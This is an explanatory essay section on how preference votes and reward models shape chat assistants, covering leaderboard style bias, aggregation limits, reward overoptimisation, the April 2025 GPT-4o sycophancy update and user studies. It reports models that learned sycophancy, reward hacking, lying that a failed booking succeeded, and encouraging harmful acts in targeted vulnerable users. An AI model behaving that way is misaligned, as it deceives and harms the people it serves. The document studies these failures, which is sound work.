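Much of the evidence on length and layout comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high, while Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

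P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's own score, and the four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly that difference predicts the vote. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes a gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) matter more between short answers. The gap comes to 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The regression estimates the β and γ values from the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

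In LMSYS's style-control analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a length difference of one unit on the rescaled measure gives the longer answer about 56 per cent of the votes. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the top model stayed first. LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality, since a model that works through a problem step by step writes more and may also answer better.

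In the site's later study of tone, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. When the regression also included length, formatting and the models' strength, the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the one for length. Most of the very positive answers' advantage therefore probably came from other differences between the answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them.

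One model that dropped after this correction was an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

Other leaderboards show similar patterns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference.

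In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard, and estimated the effects of length, formatting and language together. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of winning, in length with 8 per cent, and in variety of vocabulary with 17 per cent. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with the increase would win about 53, 52 and 54 per cent of votes, respectively. Such small differences can still change a ranking substantially when many models have similar scores. The full adjustment for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one fell by 48.

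In a smaller study, *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72 per cent of 999 decisive votes. Lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length in its regression, the reverse of what LMSYS had found. Since long answers usually contain more formatting, a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of length and formatting.

All these leaderboard studies analyse answers as models wrote them. None changed only an answer's length or layout and collected votes on both versions. The studies can therefore show which features are associated with winning, but not how many votes a feature would add by itself.

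Arena has since made style control part of its ordinary Bradley-Terry rating, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site switched its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began correcting a new set of votes for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now also ranks models by the results of tasks they carry out, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files.

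These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will still learn to favour length and formatting.

### When the preference is reasonable

Most of these findings have an innocent explanation. A rater who can't check either of two answers can reasonably pick the more confident one if confident answers are right more often. Layout and length can also benefit a user directly. Someone working out whether a furniture business can cover its costs will find the rent more quickly in a table than in a long paragraph, and may need the extra detail in a longer answer.

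Comparisons with other tests give this reply some support. If style were only a distraction, correcting for it should bring rankings by vote closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that it did. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after. This comparison covers only ten models, and benchmarks don't measure everything users need. But the results suggest that style control removes some real quality along with any bias.

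The reply is weaker for features that a model can easily produce. Hosking and colleagues made models sound knowledgeable with a one-sentence instruction that contained no information about the subject. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and sounds confident in half of them. It is right in 80 per cent of the confident answers and 60 per cent of the hesitant ones, so 30 answers are wrong. Raters who can't check the facts are sensible to prefer the confident answers. But if training on their votes makes the model always sound confident without making it more accurate, 30 answers will still be wrong, and users will no longer be able to use tone to find them. Before training, a user with time to check 50 answers could have found 20 of the errors by checking the hesitant ones. After training, the user would have to check 50 at random and would find about 15.

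## What happens when comparisons become one score and the score is maximised

Even if every rater knew exactly how much each answer would help or harm them, and voted accordingly, a model trained on their votes could still make them worse off overall. A single score per answer leaves out most of the information about who gains, who loses and by how much. Training then pushes the model towards the answers with the highest scores, including those whose scores are high by mistake.

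### What one score leaves out

Imagine that 100 users each compare answers A and B to a question about painkillers. A is shorter because it omits a warning about another drug. Sixty users gain 1 unit of benefit each from having less to read. The other 40 take that drug, and A makes each of them worse off by 10 units. If everyone votes in their own interest, A wins 60 per cent of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score about 0.4 above B's. But giving everyone A instead of B would change total benefit by 60 × 1 − 40 × 10 = −340 units.

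*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can always find the best model from people's choices alone. Suppose one model gives better answers about painkillers and another gives better answers about commas. People's choices would be the same whether they cared more about painkillers or about commas. A method that uses only those choices must pick the same model in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

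In the painkiller example, the votes depend on whether a user takes the second drug, but the reward model never receives that information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context. It also includes the instructions a rater followed and passing influences on the rater's judgement. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' votes. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns not to mention the grants, which greatly harms poorer students while saving most students a little time.

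Fitting one score per answer to such votes provably ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by the average share of votes each wins against the alternatives. Suppose the furniture example has a third answer (C) alongside the praise (A) and the costs (B), and C only tells the user to see an accountant. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 think the praise is dangerous and rank them B, C, A.

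| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B (costs) | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C (accountant) | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest average win rate. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, B's fitted score is about 0.3 above A's. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B.

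Borda count isn't obviously a bad rule here, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 people. But the developer probably didn't choose it, and the result depends on which other answers were in the data. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 and A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the comparison with voting is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can produce an enormous range of answers and changes as the developer collects more data.

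Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The two rankings can disagree when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, as with the grants. The score then gives too little weight to extreme gains and losses, though this can stop a small group with extreme wishes from dominating the result.

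Hidden context can also come from the developer's own instructions. In HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in another. Researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on all the votes. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy in predicting helpfulness votes was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

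### How much benefit the votes can miss

Real votes contain some information about intensity, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose the painkiller users chose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, with benefit in place of the score. The 40 who would lose 10 from A would almost always choose B, but the 60 who would gain 1 from A would choose it only 73 per cent of the time. A would get about 44 votes out of 100 and lose.

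Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far this randomness can help. They measure benefit from 0 to 1 and multiply differences in benefit by a constant k, so a higher k means more consistent votes. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any permitted model could achieve to the average benefit of the model the method produces.

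Suppose the log-odds that a user votes for one answer over another are k times the difference in the answers' value to that user, and k is 5. Among 100 users, answer A is worth 1 to each of 20 users and 0 to the other 80. Answer B is worth 0.1 to each of those 80 and 0 to the 20. In total, A is worth 20 and B is worth 8. Nearly all of the 20 vote for A, but so do about 30 of the 80, because they hardly care which answer they get. The vote is therefore about tied, and a developer who picks B gives users only two-fifths of the benefit they would get from A. If there are many answers like B and every pair ties, the votes can't be used to identify A.

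Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. This holds even with unlimited users. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the worst case is higher than this, but no more than its square, or about 6.4.

With the penalty, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with k. Suppose most comparisons in the data involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model learns mainly how A and B compare with C, and may rank A and B in the wrong order. The penalty then effectively rules out C, so training has to choose between A and B using that unreliable ranking. The proof relies on the data comparing answers that the starting model rarely gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers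 come from the starting model itself.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to maximising a single score, searches for a model whose answers would win at least half of the votes against any other permitted model. It always achieves the 2.5 limit when k is 5. All these figures describe worst cases, so the loss on a typical dataset may be much smaller. The figures also apply to leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry formula, where the top model could be several times less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

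### Why training widens a small gap

A score gap of 0.4 describes a fairly close vote, but training can turn it into a near certainty. How far it goes depends on β, the strength of the drift penalty. The probabilities of the two answers before training (π₀) and after ideal training (π) are related by

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the two painkiller answers equally often.

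| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the trained model gives A | Total benefit compared with always giving B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | −170 |
| 1 | 60% | −204 |
| 0.2 | 88% | −300 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −334 |

When β is 1, the model gives A as often as raters chose it, but lowering β to 0.1 means the 40 users who need the warning almost never get it.

Searching for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose the quality of answers and the reward model's errors follow independent bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 4 points above average will typically be 2 points better than average, because the other 2 points are error. High scores therefore overestimate quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

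Quality can fall when training leads a model to produce kinds of answers that raters never saw. If longer answers were usually better in the data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The model being trained can then write answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where more text only wastes the reader's time.

In tasks with many steps, a small mistake in the reward can greatly change the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simulated agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward wrongly gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent earns the most reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. An assistant that works with a user for weeks might face this problem, though one that gives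 a single answer doesn't face it in the same form.

### When the goal omits something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about goals that leave something out. A person cares about several features of the world, and an AI system pursues a goal that mentions only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

1. More of any feature is better for the person, and more of any mentioned feature raises the system's measured success.
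2. Resources are limited, so the features eventually have to be traded against one another.
3. The system keeps going until its measured success is as high as it can be.
4. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, for every level of benefit u, the possible states with at least that much benefit form a compact set (closed and bounded).
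5. At least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious harm.

Under these conditions, the person's benefit eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough. This is true whichever features the goal includes and whatever method the system uses to pursue it. The fourth condition is plausible when each feature has diminishing returns, so that each improvement takes more resources than the last and adds less benefit.

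Their example is a recommendation feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The company maximises only revenue and engagement quality. As these rise and the others fall, the total climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. If the company continues, revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1, the other two drop to zero, and the total falls to about 14.1, below the starting 16. The loss is small here because I assumed no feature can go below zero.

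The theorem fits chat assistants only loosely. Developers don't train forever, and raters seldom ignore a feature completely. They catch some factual errors, for instance, so the score usually includes at least a weak reward for accuracy. The example is still a good guide to what developers should expect, because maximising an incomplete goal can help for a long time before it does harm. Early success therefore doesn't show that further training of the same kind will be safe.

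### Measuring the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements to measure this rise and fall than they could afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the resulting judgements. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure the true result.

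One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The distance from the starting model is d = √D, where D is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. Researchers call D the KL divergence, and for best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/2b, so the gold score peaks there at a²/4b. It returns to its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2:

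| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from ten answers already gives 72 per cent of the largest possible gain, and the gain declines slowly after its peak. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score wouldn't notice the decline.

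In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed R = d(a − b ln d), where d is the distance the model moved from its starting point. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Like stopping early, a penalty for drift limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

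According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and can begin before the first pass through the training data ends.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule for how far a developer can safely go. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

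√(min(ln M, D))

where M is the number of comparisons and D is the KL divergence. A developer should therefore let D grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. Moving further adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule fitted the best results closely (R² between about 0.95 and 0.99). But a formula without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the votes were noisy. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that returns diminish steeply than that the exact formula is correct.

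The drift penalty may also fail if a few answers have enormous errors in their scores. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers wrongly scores 10,000. If training raises that rate to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence rises by less than 0.01. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the starting model. This doesn't happen with light-tailed errors, where extreme values are much rarer. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is more of a risk for future systems than for those models.

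None of these experiments measured benefit to a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further source of overoptimisation that their set-up can't capture, the gap between raters' choices and what people intend. If raters like flattery, for example, the gold model that stands in for them favours it too, and the benefit to people may peak well before the gold score does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

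One well-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

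The tests before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

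OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but later reporting suggests that the warning was more specific. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the version too sycophantic, and that management approved it because users came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a similar account from the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

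OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from the other changes, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs-up data alone caused the flattery. But it does show a weakness in the testing. The A/B tests measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and use, and the new reward also came from clicks. If users like flattery, testing whether they like the model won't reveal the flattery that training introduced.

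### Training on users' reactions

Meta has tested a similar reward in a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would give an answer from Meta's chatbot a heart emoji. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on the heart reward increased hearts by 9.7 per cent, and three times that weight increased them by 28 per cent. Both versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers optimised the heart reward too strongly, the model began ending its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

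Training on users' reactions can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds to make well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

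In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the effect didn't require this clue.

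A reward model scores each answer in its context, so the best way to earn a high average score is to give each kind of user what that kind rewards. This also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2 per cent of conversations go wrong, someone who reads 100 at random has a 13 per cent chance of missing them all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

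In another setting, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets failed, but users couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The model's scores on safety tests improved anyway.

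The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so it can't show how often real users reward harmful answers. It shows only that if a small group does so and the model can distinguish them from other users, training can teach the model to exploit them. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

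### How developers can stay below the peak

Developers have good replies to much of this, and the simplest is to optimise less. In the best-of-n example, a developer could choose from 10 answers instead of 1,400 and still get most of the benefit at little risk. But to find the peak, the developer needs a measure other than the score that training maximises. Gao and colleagues could stop at the right point because they had the gold model, but OpenAI had no equivalent for sycophancy.

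Developers can also combine several reward models, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this approach. Combining reward models should work best when they make different mistakes. If they all learned from voters who liked flattery, they will all reward flattery.

Evidence that checks on the model improve its answers is mixed. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), an ensemble of reward models from different model families and a penalty for length each led to worse answers than no check at all, as rated by an AI judge. Random audits that penalised the model for unearned reward worked better, provided they were frequent and mild. Rare, severe audits with the same average penalty barely improved quality.

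A third approach is to collect fresh votes on the model's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. The new votes cover the unfamiliar kinds of answers that the old reward model misjudged. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds, the formula from Gao and colleagues becomes

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With b = 0.2 and d = 2.5, four rounds add about 0.7 to the gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never removed the problem completely.

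Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in theory. In their model, a person who regularly updates the goal to include whatever matters most at that point can keep gaining, as long as the system changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. If the system also leaves features outside the current goal unchanged at each step, the person can reach the best possible outcome.

I think these replies are convincing about the fall after the peak. A careful developer can limit training, use several rewards and replace old votes before the model moves too far from them. But the updated goal in these replies reflects what the person really cares about, whereas fresh votes only show what raters choose. If the developer asked the 100 painkiller users to vote again, A would still win by 60 to 40.

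## Studies that measured both approval and benefit

Researchers have to measure approval and benefit in the same study to find out whether people like answers that leave them worse off. Approval is fairly easy to record, because people can rate an assistant, choose between two, or say whether they would use one again. Benefit is harder to record, and the measures researchers have used (exam marks, working time, symptoms of depression and willingness to apologise) each cover only a small part of how well a person's life is going.

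### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Counting only answers that took a clear position, the models endorsed the user's action in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts and 47 per cent of the harmful statements. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more often than people.

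Overall, the paper reports that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure matches the average of 51, 47 and 48, so it is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. The human rate for the forum posts is zero by design, because the researchers picked posts that readers had condemned.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels, adapted from forum posts whose writers had been at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a real quarrel from their own past in an eight-turn live chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The table shows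 the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
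| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, and often described it as objective or fair. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read a critical one. A warm tone made no difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. They rated replies more highly when they thought a human had written them, but those replies influenced them no more than replies they attributed to an AI.

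Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. For the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, and someone whose colleague had bullied them might be better off feeling less inclined to apologise. Apologies also benefit the other person first, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it or whether the relationship recovered.

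Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, in the *Science* letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the human baselines, because highly rated online comments may not resemble the advice people get in real life, where friends also flatter one another. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's warning that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and put people off using them. In a response to the letter, Cheng and colleagues say that the right baseline depends on the role an AI plays. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with online workers as the baseline. It is not yet known whether close friends would agree with users as often as AI does.

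Meng's objection affects the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply. Participants preferred the kind that made them less willing to make amends.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version and followed people for longer. They used GPT-4o for every version and changed only its instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. Because the model tended to validate people even when not told to, the researchers used a second step to remove remaining praise from the neutral answers.

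They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of these versions or to a group with no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After their conversations, users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful and felt better. They also intended more strongly to act on the advice. A test of whether users liked the model, such as the one OpenAI trusted before its GPT-4o update, would have favoured the sycophantic version.

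The benefits did not extend beyond the chats. Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the sycophantic version felt no more understood by other people, were no more open to being wrong and had no better emotional well-being. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI changed what people compared their friends with. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, but this gap was only 0.13 for users of the sycophantic version. The gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction.

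A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm. So the trial is better evidence that what people rated higher brought them no wider benefit than that it left them worse off.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer might therefore have got a different result by asking which advice was most useful instead of which version people preferred.

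In another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, users had one conversation about a conflict. Afterward, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral version did. The experiment's questions differed from those in Cheng's earlier study, but the results suggest that some of the large effects in that study came from criticism making people doubt themselves.

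*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined ordinary repeated use. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI. Depending on the group, the AI remembered earlier conversations, had information from a survey about them, or had no information about them. In all three groups, people found the AI more useful and more competent each day, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. People whose AI remembered earlier conversations or had no information about them also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose AI had the survey information did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

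All three groups used an AI, so the study can't show that AI caused the change. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone warier of asking a friend. The study also didn't measure the quality of the advice participants got from the AI or from people, so it is unclear whether being less comfortable asking people for advice is a harm. The rising ratings are easier to interpret. Participants' ratings of the AI's usefulness rose over a week, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm AI faded over a month. Initial ratings can therefore be higher or lower than later ones, depending on what people are rating.

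### Advice that people followed

People can show approval by acting on advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the AI. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

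The researchers combined ten questionnaires about mood and well-being into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, perhaps because talking about a hobby is more cheerful. By the follow-up this difference had disappeared, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. About 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group had developed more serious symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the type of conversation made no apparent difference.

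People who followed the AI's advice improved more than people who ignored it. But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about a hobby, so the advice about personal problems probably wasn't the reason. People who are ready to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked people at the follow-up whether following the advice had made them feel better. The two groups gave similar answers, consistent with the questionnaires. If a developer had counted how many people followed the advice, personal advice would have looked more valuable than a chat about hobbies, but ratings given weeks later would have shown no difference.

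Three weeks may be too short to notice the benefits of career advice, and a general well-being score could easily miss the benefit of a conversation about knee pain. The researchers also screened every message and replaced any that looked harmful, so their results apply to a safer system than the one most people use. People whose AI had personal information about them followed its advice slightly more often than people whose AI had none (77.7 per cent compared with 73.6) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. But their well-being was still no higher than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

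### Thumbs-up for conversations that users might regret

The experiments covered so far used assigned topics or specially instructed models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary conversations with Claude. They looked for ones that could disempower the user, which they define as leading the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agencies were spying on them. In others, it wrote messages to a romantic partner that users appeared to send word for word.

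The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's beliefs, occurred in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true whether the risk involved false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or delegated actions.

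Ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some wrote that they had regretted a message instantly, or that "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

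The low ratings from users with regrets are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified regret from complaints to Claude, and a user who has just complained is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The group also excludes people who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation.

All of this evidence is observational. Nobody randomly assigned some users a more cautious answer, so the ratings don't show which answer those users would have preferred. The pattern held across topics, which makes it less likely that popular topics explain it. But Sharma and colleagues say their results could reflect a robust desire among users to hand over some decisions. Someone exhausted by a divorce might reasonably ask for a finished email to a lawyer and be glad to get one. The classification measures the risk of harm, and many users in the flagged conversations may not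 have been harmed.

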